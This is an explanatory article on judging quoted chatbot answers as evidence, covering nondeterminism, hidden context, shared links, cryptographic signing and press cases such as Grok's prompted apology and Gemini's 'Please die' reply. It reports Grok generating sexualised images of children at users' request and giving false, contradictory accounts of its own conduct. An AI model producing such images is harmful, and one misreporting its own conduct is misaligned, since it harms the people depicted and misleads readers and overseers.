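# Authenticating chatbot conversations quoted as evidence

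## What a quoted chatbot answer leaves out

A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, statistical models trained on very large amounts of text. People now quote chatbot answers as evidence. A customer quotes a shop's chatbot in a dispute over a refund, a party to a lawsuit files pages of conversation as an exhibit, and a newspaper prints a striking reply. Readers usually see much less than the transcript, which is the record of a conversation's prompts and answers. They often see only one sentence or a screenshot.

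Four questions bear on the value of a quoted chatbot answer: whether the system produced these words, what is missing from the record, how often the system answers this way, and whether the answer is true. Each needs a separate answer because of how chatbots work.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token from what it has written so far and from its context, which is everything it receives before it answers: the question, the earlier turns of the conversation, and several kinds of text that the user may never have seen. The software then picks a token at random, with likelier tokens picked more often, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This is called sampling. One different word near the beginning can change the rest of the answer.

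Even if developers switch off the randomness by always taking the most likely token, answers may still differ. In a 2025 article, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines describes a test with Qwen3, an openly available model. With the randomness off, the company sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum, and that order depended on how many requests the server was handling at once. When the company rewrote the arithmetic routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

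The public websites offer no such setting. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 questions that call for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and the search chatbot Perplexity, asking each question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. Two answers to the same question on the same site named a different first item 32% of the time, and at most 0.062% of the pairs matched word for word. Retyping a quoted prompt and getting different wording therefore does not show that the quotation was forged.

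How much the substance of an answer changes depends on the question. For product recommendations, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that ChatGPT's lists for identical queries overlapped by only 0.178 on average, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Security advice is more consistent. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models 270 questions from real users, ten times each, and the three commercial models answered between 92% and 97% of them consistently. Yet two Claude answers about HTTPS, the protocol that secures web connections, contradicted each other on what it guarantees, though both had scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality. It is hard to guess which questions will get consistent answers. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that topic, wording and the other features they coded explained only about a fifth of the differences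 between prompts. Checking how typical a quoted answer is therefore requires asking the question many times.

### The parts of the context a reader does not see

Asking a chatbot the same question again is a valid test only if the context is the same, and much of the context is hidden. The context begins with the system prompt, the instructions from the provider or developer that the model reads before the user's words. Anthropic publishes system prompts for Claude, but the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in September 2026 that the published text leaves out important portions. He had received a reply from Claude saying that sections about memory, web search and file creation are added to the prompt depending on which features are enabled in a session. A model's account of its own context is weak evidence, though this one matched what Willison could see.

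Many providers insert a hidden line giving the current date, and even this can affect a chatbot's answers. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the same questions and changed only the date, using the days of 2024. The share of correct answers differed between a model's best and worst dates by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 on mathematics problems. No date was better in general. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which receives the date on OpenAI's own servers, varied by up to 4 points within a week. These differences are in scores over whole sets of questions, so the date will not change whether most individual answers are correct, but a reader shown one answer cannot tell whether it is an exception.

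Users can also add hidden text through custom instructions, which they write once and the software adds to every conversation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, these can be up to 5,000 characters long on paid plans, and people who open a shared link (a web address where OpenAI displays a copy of a conversation) do not see them. A user can write an instruction that slants the answers, copy a quotation and then delete the instruction.

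Memory is harder to account for, because the user did not necessarily write it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved details, files and connected email among the things that can shape an answer. They can also shape the wording of a web search, and so the results the model reads. ChatGPT may list personal sources below an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor, and shared links omit the list entirely. An honest user can therefore unknowingly pass on an incomplete record.

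Nor does the name on the screen settle which model answered. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, had five chatbot configurations rate the same policies twice a day for 30 days and found three changes behind unchanged names:

- On six days Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later date for the end of its training data, and on exactly those days its comments were about 16% longer.
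- Mistral's chatbot lost about a point of confidence on a five-point scale after a change that showed in the interface mainly as a renamed option.
- Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral verdicts on five days, and Vasilyev could not find out why.

Some substitutions are deliberate. According to the system prompt Anthropic publishes for Opus 5, a user who selected the stronger Fable 5 may get an answer from Opus 5 instead, because safeguards redirect queries on some topics. Providers also revise and withdraw models. In February 2026, according to its release notes, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant without changing its name and, three days later, removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. As a result, nobody can now check a GPT-4o quotation by asking ChatGPT the same question again.

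A quoted chatbot answer may also leave out earlier drafts. Most chatbots let a user replace an answer by regenerating it, or edit a prompt already sent and have the model answer the new version. GitHub's *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot Chat* (2025) recommended both to programmers, who could switch between the versions to see which worked best. Since September 2025, ChatGPT has also let users fork a conversation at any message into a separate thread, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just quietly rolled out a game-changing upgrade* reported. An exchange quoted as one question and one answer may therefore contain the third wording of the question and the eighth answer to it. The user may lose access to the drafts as well. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour*, one user complained that after an edit the earlier branch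 was no longer accessible.

Rewording a question can change a chatbot's answer more than rerunning it does. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) compared brand recommendations for the same buying question in two natural wordings. The lists overlapped by 14–29%, against 50–61% when they reran one wording unchanged. The four researchers work at a marketing firm and studied brand recommendations, but their result is a reason to quote the exact question with an answer rather than a paraphrase.

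### One quotation, four possible conversations

In a hypothetical case, a shop accepts returns for 30 days and has a chatbot on its website. A customer who bought a coffee machine 45 days ago posts this sentence online as the chatbot's answer: "Yes, you can return it; the limit is 60 days." The post could have come from quite different conversations.

A customer's post quoting a shop's chatbot as giving a 60-day limit could be misleading in several ways. The chatbot may have written "30 days" and the customer changed the words. The customer may have first asked it to play a rival shop with a 60-day limit, and left that request out of the post. The chatbot may have given 60 days as its real answer, then corrected itself two lines later when the customer mentioned the date of purchase, and the post stops before the correction. Or the customer may have asked the same question in fifty new conversations,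 got "30 days" in forty-nine of them, and posted the other one.

A quoted answer is authentic if the named system produced those words. Only the altered answer fails this test. In the other three conversations, the shop would find the sentence if it searched its own logs.

A complete record includes everything that shaped the answer. The role-play post omits the request that produced the 60-day figure. The correction came too late to shape the quoted sentence, but it was part of what the chatbot told the customer, so a record that omits it misleads in the same way.

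Typicality is how often the system gives such an answer under the same conditions. For the customer who asked fifty times, it was once in fifty. The chatbot might say "60 days" every time with the role-play request in place, and almost never without it. Nobody can measure typicality without knowing the context, so gaps in the record make typicality uncertain too.

Reliability is whether a reader can trust the answer to be true. The shop's limit is 30 days, so the quoted sentence is false no matter which conversation produced it.

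A quoted answer can be authentic, typical, true or shown with its full context without meeting any of the other three conditions. The customer may post a real answer that misstates the policy and came up once in fifty tries, and leave out the role-play request that prompted it. That quotation is only authentic. If the customer instead publishes the entire context, including the system prompt, but changes one digit of the answer, the context is complete, but the answer is forged, untypical and false. Someone who never opened the chat may invent an answer that happens to match the wrong limit the chatbot gives everyone because it works from an outdated page. The invented answer is then typical. And if the shop moved to 60 days this morning while its chatbot still says 30, an invented quotation that says 60 is true, even with no context.

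The difference between a typical answer and a reliable one is the easiest to overlook, because people tend to believe an answer that keeps coming back. In tests by Kim and colleagues, Llama 4 gave consistent answers to 97.4% of the questions, the most of the five models, but had the lowest quality score, 6.71 out of 10. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which tested models on exam questions about a method of managing software projects, likewise warns that a model can be consistent but systematically wrong, for instance by misreading restrictive wording in a question. Conversely, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues note that a model whose answer changes may be rotating through several valid options.

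The claim determines which of the four properties a person needs. A customer who says "the shop's chatbot told me 60 days" needs the quote to be authentic and complete, and the complaint may be that the answer was false. A journalist who writes that the chatbot misleads customers also needs the quote to be typical. Only a reader who wants to know the returns policy needs the answer to be reliable, and that reader would do better to look up the policy.

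### Why a screenshot proves little

Forging the coffee-machine answer takes less than a minute and no skill with images. When a browser opens a web page, it downloads a copy of the text to the user's computer and displays that copy. The developer tools built into common desktop browsers let anyone replace a sentence in it. The shop's server still holds "30 days", but the customer's screen shows "60 days" in the right typeface beside the right logo. A screenshot taken at that moment accurately shows the altered page, and it still shows "60 days" after the page is reloaded and the original text returns. An expert who searches the image for retouching will find none, because the text was changed before the screenshot was taken.

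Saved text is no safer. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that people can silently edit an exported conversation. Their design, *VCT*, uses two standard cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures, to produce transcripts that outsiders can check.

### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if any character of the data changes. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has publicly shown how to construct two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash. If the shop files the hash of each conversation when it ends, anyone who later receives the transcript can recompute the hash and see whether it still matches, which it won't if even one digit has been altered.

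However, the method for computing a hash is public, so a customer who changes "30" to "60" can compute a new hash for the altered text and present the two together. The comparison is useful only if the original hash comes from a source the customer could not tamper with.

A digital signature supplies that link. The signer makes the signature with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check who signed the data and that it hasn't been altered. The arithmetic of RSA, one of the older schemes, fits on a few lines if the numbers are unrealistically small. Suppose the shop's public key is the pair 33 and 3, its secret key is 7, and the hash of the transcript is 4.

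1. To sign, the shop raises 4 to the power of its secret key, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is the signature.
2. To check, a reader raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. It matches the hash, so the signature is valid.
3. If the customer alters the transcript and its hash becomes 5, the same check still yields 4, and the mismatch exposes the change.

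The customer would need a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by the key. With a key as small as 33, the customer could soon find 14 by trial and error. Real RSA keys have more than 600 digits, which makes trial and error hopeless.

A signature proves only that the signer signed that text, so a forged transcript signed with the customer's own key will pass the check. In the design by Xing and colleagues, the user and the provider's server both sign, so a recipient can confirm that they signed the same record. Chains and trees of hashes extend this protection to a whole account. What is signed matters as much as who signs it. If the shop signs each answer separately, the customer can still drop the role-play request and present a valid signature on the sentence about 60 days. The shop's software would also sign the one odd answer in fifty, just as it would the other forty-nine.

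## Press quotations: the Grok "apology" of January 2026

In early January 2026, newspapers and broadcasters reported that the chatbot Grok had apologised for generating a sexualised image of two young girls. The apology was a real post on the social network X, but many reports left out that an X user had asked Grok for the apology.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, develops Grok and runs X. Users can tag Grok's account in a post, and the software publishes the chatbot's answer as another post, as Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) explains. With most chatbots only the user sees the conversation, but here reporters could read both the question and the answer for themselves.

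### From the image to the apology

In late December 2025, X users were asking Grok to alter photographs of women and children to show them in underwear or swimwear. According to The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, one user asked Grok to put two young girls in "sexy underwear", and Grok generated and posted the image. X later suspended that user's account.

According to The London Economic's *Grok says ‘Meesa so sorry’ for sharing indecent images of young girls* (2026), another user then asked Grok to estimate the girls' ages, and the answer was early to mid teens. The user then asked about the legal consequences of making such a picture. Grok's reply, dated 30 December, cited US federal law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Finally, the user told Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", as quoted in Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice*.

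The resulting note began "Dear Community" and expressed deep regret for an image of "two young girls (estimated ages 12-16)". It mentioned possible violations of US law on CSAM and called the incident "a failure in safeguards". It also said xAI was reviewing the matter, and closed "Sincerely, Grok". The Daily Beast dated the note to Wednesday 31 December, while the copy in The London Economic is dated 1 January, probably because of a time difference.

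Other users then asked for different versions. One requested "a defiant non-apology". The reply had the same greeting, but it dismissed the image as "just pixels", advised anyone upset to log off, and ended "Unapologetically, Grok". Another user asked for the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from *Star Wars*. On 2 January, Grok's account posted "Meesa so sorry, community!"

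Reporters who asked xAI for comment received the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies." But an xAI employee, Parsa Tajik, told an X user that the team was looking into tightening its guardrails, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal. Over the following weekend, X warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Lorenz (2026), in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, was right that neither Musk nor xAI had apologised, but she overlooked both statements when she wrote on 6 January that nobody at the company had spoken out.

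### What the news reports left out

Reuters' first report, *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026), relied on three other Grok replies to X users. It quoted one about "isolated cases", one about "urgently fixing" lapses and one with the phrase "no system is 100% foolproof", all without the users' questions. It did not quote the apology note, so only part of Techdirt's complaint that outlets had announced both an apology and a fix applies to Reuters, the part about the fix.

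CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* misled readers by quoting the note without the request and saying that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility", when the chatbot had written the note on instruction. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Faces Criticism After Grok Chatbox is Used* went further and wrongly reported that the people behind the chatbot had issued an apology.

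Some outlets reported the request in the article but gave a different impression in the headline. The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* (2026) mentioned in its second paragraph that the post came "after a user asked for an apology". The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* attributed the admission to X, the company, in its headline. Its body reported that a user had demanded a "sincere apology", which is close to the real wording but not the same. Anyone who saw only the headline on a phone or in a search result would have missed the correction in the article.

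Bloomberg was more careful, writing that Grok had "generated a post on X in response to users' questions". Readers could tell from this that users had prompted the text, although the story did not give the questions.

Reuters later revised its story. The new version, *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), dropped Grok's statements and relied on the agency's own reporting. In ten minutes on 2 January, its reporters counted 102 attempts to have Grok put people in photographs into bikinis, and found that Grok had fully complied with at least 21. The copy published by the Malaysian newspaper The Star has no note that an earlier version had treated the chatbot as a source. Techdirt noticed that the old headline survived in the web address. At the end of March, Pakistan's Express Tribune still had the first version on its website under the original headline.

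Axios' *Elon Musk's Grok under fire for generating explicit AI images of minors* (2026) has an editor's note saying only that the story "has been updated with additional reporting". According to Techdirt, most of the misleading headlines were still online several days later. A reader of an early story would have had no easy way to learn what was wrong with it.

### How the prompt shaped the apology

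The Grok note was authentic, not a forged screenshot. xAI's software produced the words and published them on the chatbot's own account. But the press quotations left out the prompt, which appeared just above the reply.

The request was a leading prompt, meaning one whose wording already contains the conclusion or attitude that the answer expresses. A user who asks for a "heartfelt apology note" has decided that something wrong happened, that the writer is to blame, and that the tone should be remorseful. The regret depended on that wording, since Grok's answer expressed none when a user asked for a defiant statement instead.

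The details probably came from the conversation too. The age range in the note fits the estimate Grok had given earlier, and the reference to US law follows its earlier answer about penalties. Grok uses earlier posts in this way. After it praised Adolf Hitler in July 2025, a statement on the @grok account, quoted in part by Willison (2025), attributed this to an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, which had led Grok to stick too closely to earlier posts in a thread. A model that receives a thread about an image, the children's ages and the relevant law can write a convincing confession from that material alone.

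Repeating the request would not have exposed the problem, because Grok would probably have produced a heartfelt apology nearly every time it was asked for one. A more useful check is to prompt for the opposite answer, as the X users did, and see which claims appear in both answers. The claim that Grok had generated an image appeared in both the apology and the defiant reply, but this is weak confirmation because both requests came in a thread where the claim was already treated as fact.

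### Why a chatbot is a poor witness to its own conduct

Grok's replies about its own behaviour contradicted each other within a day. The Daily Beast reported that on Thursday 1 January a user asked Grok whether it had generated such pictures of minors. The reply began "I've reviewed recent interactions" and said there had been "isolated cases". On Friday, Grok's answer to another user stated that it did not generate any images of children in bikinis.

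Outside evidence contradicts the denial and casts doubt on the word "isolated". Reuters identified several cases of sexualised images of children. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit AI Forensics had examined 20,000 images Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. About 2% showed a person who appeared to be 18 or younger, and 30 images showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. According to a news report in the records of the House Judiciary Committee (2026), a research group estimated from a sample that Grok had produced more than 23,000 sexual images of children.

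The sentence "I've reviewed recent interactions" is not evidence that a review took place. Training does not give a language model a record of the pictures it later makes for other people. It could report on them only if the software searched for them and added the results to its context, and the reply does not show whether that happened.

A model has even less information about its maker's plans. It has no access to what xAI's managers have decided unless someone has written it down and the text has reached the model through training or context. The promise that "we" were "urgently fixing" the lapses may have been based on fact, because Tajik had already posted about tightening the guardrails and Grok's reply resembled his post. If so, Tajik was the source worth quoting. Techdirt overstated the opposite case when it wrote that there was no evidence at all that xAI saw any failure.

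Grok's later output gives some indication of how urgent the repair was. Techdirt quotes a count the magazine Wired made on Tuesday 6 January, which found that Grok had produced at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes. The count concerned women, so it does not show whether xAI had fixed the problem with images of minors. Landers, Cuevas and Craig reported for PBS that Musk eventually restricted Grok after an international outcry, but this does not establish that anyone was working on the restrictions when Grok generated its promise of a fix.

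The CBS News article shows how easily a chatbot's words can be mistaken for its company's position. It quotes Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an organisation that works against sexual violence, criticising "xAI saying" that the cases were isolated. The word "isolated" came from one of Grok's replies. The only response from xAI that CBS News reported was "Legacy Media Lies".

### Does the account speak for the company?

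There is a serious argument for treating Grok's posts as statements by xAI, because a company that automates its public statements should not be able to disown the embarrassing ones. xAI built the chatbot, gave it an account under the product's name, and let it publish without a person checking each post, and some of the replies used "we".

xAI had also used the account for its own announcements. Connecticut Public's *Grok, X's AI chatbot, is under scrutiny* (2025), a broadcast from July 2025, reported that X had "issued an apology via Grok" for the chatbot's "horrific behavior", and The Decoder attributed that apology to xAI. The July statement was a company announcement, with an explanation of how Grok's instructions had gone wrong. A reporter who remembered it could reasonably have wondered whether the January note was another. Lorenz quotes the technology journalist Casey Newton, who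 had some sympathy for reporters who had asked the company for comment and were left with nothing but Grok's reply.

The argument shows that xAI is responsible for publishing the words, but not that anyone there wrote, approved or believed them, as readers would infer from "X admits". The pronouns in a Grok post don't reliably show who wrote it. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* describes an earlier reply in which the account answered a question about Musk in the first person, as though he were writing. A reporter can tell a company statement from a chatbot reply by looking at what came before the post. The January note answered a stranger's request, and the same account would give a defiant version to the next person who asked for one.

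Lorenz compares quoting Grok to treating headlines in Google's search results as a statement from Google. The comparison understates xAI's role, because search results mostly lead to other people's pages, while xAI's own software wrote the note. But she is right that reporters should have led with the company's refusal to answer. The Present Age proposed the headline "xAI Responds to CSAM Reports With 'Legacy Media Lies'". Literary Hub describes a collection of examples by the writer Ketan Joshi, who objected that phrases such as "Grok apologizes" shift responsibility away from the people who built the system.

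### Two older transcripts: LaMDA and Bing

Journalists and their sources had faced the problem of presenting a chatbot conversation before. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published *Is LaMDA Sentient? — an Interview*, a conversation with LaMDA, a language model that Google had not released to the public. In his introduction, he said that he and a collaborator had joined several chat sessions into one text. He also said that they had edited some of their own prompts for readability and marked the edits, but had not changed LaMDA's answers.

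The disclosure was honest, but it left readers unable to reconstruct the conversation. In a spliced text, the turns printed above an answer may not be the ones the model received before writing it. The prompts had also been edited, so readers could not see their original wording. One was leading even in its edited form. In it, Lemoine told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient and asked whether that was true, and LaMDA agreed.

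In February 2023, by contrast, The New York Times published a long transcript alongside a column by Kevin Roose, who had spent about two hours talking with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot had professed love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The transcript showed readers that Roose had introduced the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", a hidden side of the personality, and had pressed the chatbot to describe its own. Where Bing had deleted an answer after displaying it, a note in brackets summarised it.

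Readers could use the Bing transcript to judge how far the questions had produced the answers, which they could not do from the Grok headlines. The transcript still lacked Microsoft's hidden instructions to the model, and one conversation could not show how often Bing behaved this way.

### What newsroom guidance asks for

In 2023 the Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, advised journalists to avoid language that attributes human characteristics to AI systems (Meir, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*). By that standard, "Grok apologizes" was already a poor headline. But the advice concerns the choice of verb, so a reporter could follow it and still omit the prompt. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) lists additions to the May 2026 edition on "AI agent", "AI slop" and "vibe coding", none of which deals with quoting a chatbot.

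Other recent guidance concentrates on how journalists use AI in their own work. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that AP's revised rules require a journalist to review all AI output. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) keeps journalists responsible for everything they publish. Poynter's separate advice on disclosure (2025) is to be transparent about exactly how a newsroom used AI in its content. Applied to a quoted chatbot answer, that principle would include disclosing the prompt, but editors have to infer this themselves.

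The news industry has no common rule. In May, The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026) found no consistent guidelines from journalism organisations for using generative AI or covering it. In July, Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) observed that news organisations were having to decide for themselves.

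Academic citation guides are more specific. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Citation, Documentation of Sources* tells writers to credit a chatbot whenever they use its text, and accepts naming the tool as enough for most kinds of writing. A guide from Trinity University (2025) also calls for the prompt and the model version if possible, and for a note on whether the text has been edited, summarised or truncated. These details were missing from the January coverage. A news report could meet most of that standard in one sentence: "Asked by an X user to 'write a heartfelt apology note', xAI's chatbot Grok generated one; the company itself did not apologise."

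## Shared conversation links and screenshots

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* presents shared links as a replacement for "burdensome" screenshots. A link is also better evidence than a screenshot because anyone who opens it receives the text from OpenAI's server, and a customer cannot alter that text by editing the page in a browser.

Readers get this protection only if they open the link themselves and check that the address is on OpenAI's domain. A screenshot of a shared page is as easy to forge as any other screenshot, and a forger can put a lookalike page at a similar address.

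### What a ChatGPT link shows

ChatGPT users can share a whole chat or a single answer. In the FAQ's example, a link to a whole chat with ten prompts shows all ten and their answers, so it would reveal a role-play request or a leading question near the beginning. A link made with the share button on one answer shows only that answer. A user could tell ChatGPT to repeat the sentence "The shop accepts returns for 60 days", share only the reply, and have a genuine OpenAI page with that sentence on it.

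Even when a link covers the whole chat, the user chooses where it ends. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link from a personal account leaves out messages added later unless the user updates it. A customer could create the link before telling the chatbot the date of purchase, and viewers would not see the chatbot correct its earlier answer after learning the date.

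Viewers never see the user's custom instructions, which is a larger gap. OpenAI applies changes to these instructions immediately, even in existing conversations, so a chat can begin under one set and end under another. The user can supply the instructions separately, because OpenAI includes them in the data export available on request, but could edit that file before handing it over.

The title on a shared page is weak evidence too. OpenAI's *How to Update a Shared Link* explains that the creator can change it, usually without changing the address. A title such as "ChatGPT admits it lied" may therefore be the user's own opinion. Links are also anonymous unless the creator chooses to show a name, so a link can show that somebody had the conversation without showing that it was the person who posted it. The data export helps connect a link to an account, because it lists the identifiers of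 the account's shared links.

The content at a link can also change, because the user can add newer messages by selecting "Update link". Two people who open the same link a week apart may therefore read different versions of the conversation. Anyone who cites a link should note when they opened it and keep a copy.

Links from company and university workspaces, by contrast, can update automatically to include later messages, and only eligible members of the same workspace can open them. An employee could use one to show a colleague ChatGPT's answer, but a customer or journalist outside the company could not check it.

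The user can remove a shared page at any time by deleting the link, the chat or the account. A viewer who has continued the conversation keeps a copy, but only in a private account that outsiders cannot inspect. A missing page is not a sign of forgery, because OpenAI advises users to delete links they no longer need, and an honest user may have closed an account.

### Claude, Gemini and Grok

The other large providers offer similar links but hide different things. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* describes a snapshot of a Claude conversation that leaves out attached files. If a user attaches an invented returns policy with a 60-day limit and asks Claude to summarise it, viewers see Claude state the limit confidently but cannot read the policy. According to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*, viewers also cannot see the raw data Claude retrieves from connected tools. These omissions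 protect users' privacy but remove some of the context readers need to judge the answer.

According to Google, Gemini users can share an entire chat or a single prompt with its response. The single-prompt link is more informative than ChatGPT's equivalent because it includes the prompt, so a reader would at least see if the user had asked Gemini to repeat a sentence. Gemini also lets users build "Gems", custom versions of the chatbot with standing instructions. The shared page gives the Gem's name, but the user decides whether to include the instructions.

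xAI (2025) explains how to make and remove a Grok link, but not what the page leaves out. *ShareChat*, a research collection of shared conversations, fills in some details. The pages it gathered from Claude and Grok exposed "thinking blocks", text that the model generates while working towards an answer, and *ShareChat* (2025) found a time for each turn only on ChatGPT and Grok pages.

| Provider | Shown | Hidden | Who can remove the link | Model and date |
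|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Whole chat up to sharing, or one answer | Custom instructions; list of personal sources | The user | Time of each turn available in 2025; help pages do not mention the model |
| Claude | All messages up to sharing, and documents or small apps Claude made | Attached files; raw data from tools | The user | Help pages mention neither |
| Gemini | Whole chat, or one prompt and its answer; uploaded images | User's name; a Gem's instructions, unless the user includes them | The user; Google by default after six months | Both appear in one user's copy from 2026 |
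| Grok | The conversation | Not specified by xAI | The user | Time of each turn available in 2025; xAI's guide does not mention the model |

The Gemini entry for model and date rests on only one transcript, which a user posted on a code-sharing site. *Hello There, Mr. Google* (brettwhitty, 2026) lists a creation date, a publication date one day later, and the model as "Gemini (Fast)". That label names a speed setting, so even when a page shows it, readers may not be able to tell which version of the model answered.

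### The forged AI Overviews of May 2024

On 14 May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews, which uses a language model to write a summary above the ordinary search results. People soon posted many screenshots of absurd answers on social media. One seemed to show Google suggesting jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge as a remedy for depression. The New York Times' *Google’s A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) at first treated it as a real result. The newspaper corrected the article on 24 May, citing a Google spokeswoman who said the result was fake and had never appeared.

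At the end of the month Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in a blog post, *AI Overviews*, that people had shared "a very large number" of fake screenshots, and that dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared. But she acknowledged that other answers that looked just as unlikely were real. Google had advised people to use glue to keep cheese on pizza, drawing on a joke in a forum, and to eat rocks, drawing on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Readers could not have told the real answers from the fake ones by how ridiculous they were.

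Reid encouraged people who saw such screenshots to run the search themselves, which is a poor test for forgery. Google had just made more than a dozen changes to the system, some of them intended to stop it from answering nonsensical questions, so a genuine answer could have disappeared by the time anyone checked. Answers also varied from one search to the next. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2024), the agency asked about edible wild mushrooms twice, about a week apart, and got different answers, both with problems. Google's spokeswoman had told the Times that some examples were "doctored or that we couldn't reproduce", but an answer Google couldn't reproduce may still have been genuine.

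The case that the bridge screenshot was a forgery therefore rests mainly on Google's word. Readers had no shared page to check, and Reid's post included no search records that an outsider could verify. Google was in a good position to know whether the screenshot was real, but it had an obvious interest in calling it fake. Reid's denial is still believable because the same post admitted to the glue and rocks answers, which were also embarrassing.

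The correction did not stop the false story from spreading. Four days later, The New Daily (2024) listed jumping off the bridge among the advice that users had received. Quartz presented the bridge advice as a real case before quoting Reid's statement about fakes in the same article.

Even a genuine screenshot can mislead if it shows too little. The Times described an overview that told people in bold type to clean a washing machine with "chlorine bleach and white vinegar", which give off a harmful gas when mixed. In smaller type, it told them to use one and then the other. A screenshot cropped to the bold words would be authentic but would omit that instruction. According to Search Engine Journal, Google later called many of the examples in The Guardian's reporting on health summaries "incomplete screenshots".

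### The Gemini reply of November 2024

In November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults. Tom's Hardware reported that after about 20 prompts, the chatbot produced a message that called him "a burden on society" and ended "Please die. Please." The message looked at least as unlikely as the forged search results, but Reddy's sister posted a shared link on Reddit along with the screenshots, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

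The link largely settled whether the message was authentic, because readers could open it and find the message on Google's own page. Google then confirmed the message in a statement, quoted in CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, in which it called the reply "non-sensical" and a violation of its policies. Google had publicly disowned forged screenshots in May, so it would have had good reason to do the same here if the reply had been fake.

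Readers could also examine the earlier turns, which showed a long series of homework questions and ordinary answers. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die*, one reader pointed out that the student seemed to be pasting in questions from an online test, along with stray text from the web page. The same reader thought the reply was a fitting response to cheating, which is speculation about why the model produced it. But anyone could check the observation about the pasted questions against the earlier turns, which a screenshot of the last message would have hidden.

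Many people remained suspicious after they had seen the page. Al-Sibai described two theories in *Google's Gemini Chatbot Explodes at User, Calling Them "Stain on the Universe"*: the user had built a Gem designed to behave badly, or had inserted a message and then hidden it. Readers could partly check the first theory because, according to Google's sharing page, a chat made with a Gem carries the Gem's name. Some readers took the stray word "Listen" in the last prompt for a trace of a spoken command, while others thought it was the label of an audio button copied from the test page, and readers cannot tell from the shared page which explanation is right.

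Reddy told CBS News that he had done nothing to provoke the reply. Google confirmed that Gemini had generated it and did not blame him. But the company did not answer CBS's specific questions about whether someone could manipulate Gemini into producing such a message, so its confirmation did not fully establish what had led to the reply.

One link also could not show how often Gemini produced such messages. Google told Information Age that this appeared to be "an isolated incident, specific to this conversation". PPC Land then reported further hostile replies on 15 November, based on screenshots posted on X. In the screenshots, a user wrote "But I don't want to", and Gemini continued to urge them to die. The wording suggests that someone had continued Reddy's conversation, which Gemini's shared links allow. If so, the threatening message was already in the context when Gemini wrote the new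 replies, so they are poor evidence that the first one was typical.

Google also told Information Age that it was working to disable further sharing or continuation of the conversation. It had a good safety reason, but this means a company can withdraw the page that proves a criticism of its product. AI Incident Database's *Incident 845* lists the chat's address, and anyone who follows it relies on Google to keep the page available.

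### Shared chats in search engines

Shared links let anyone check a quoted conversation, but they also let anyone read it, and many users did not expect strangers to find theirs. In 2025 OpenAI briefly let users make shared chats discoverable by search engines. The option was off by default and came with a warning, but Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed more than 4,500 conversations, some highly personal. OpenAI withdrew the feature.

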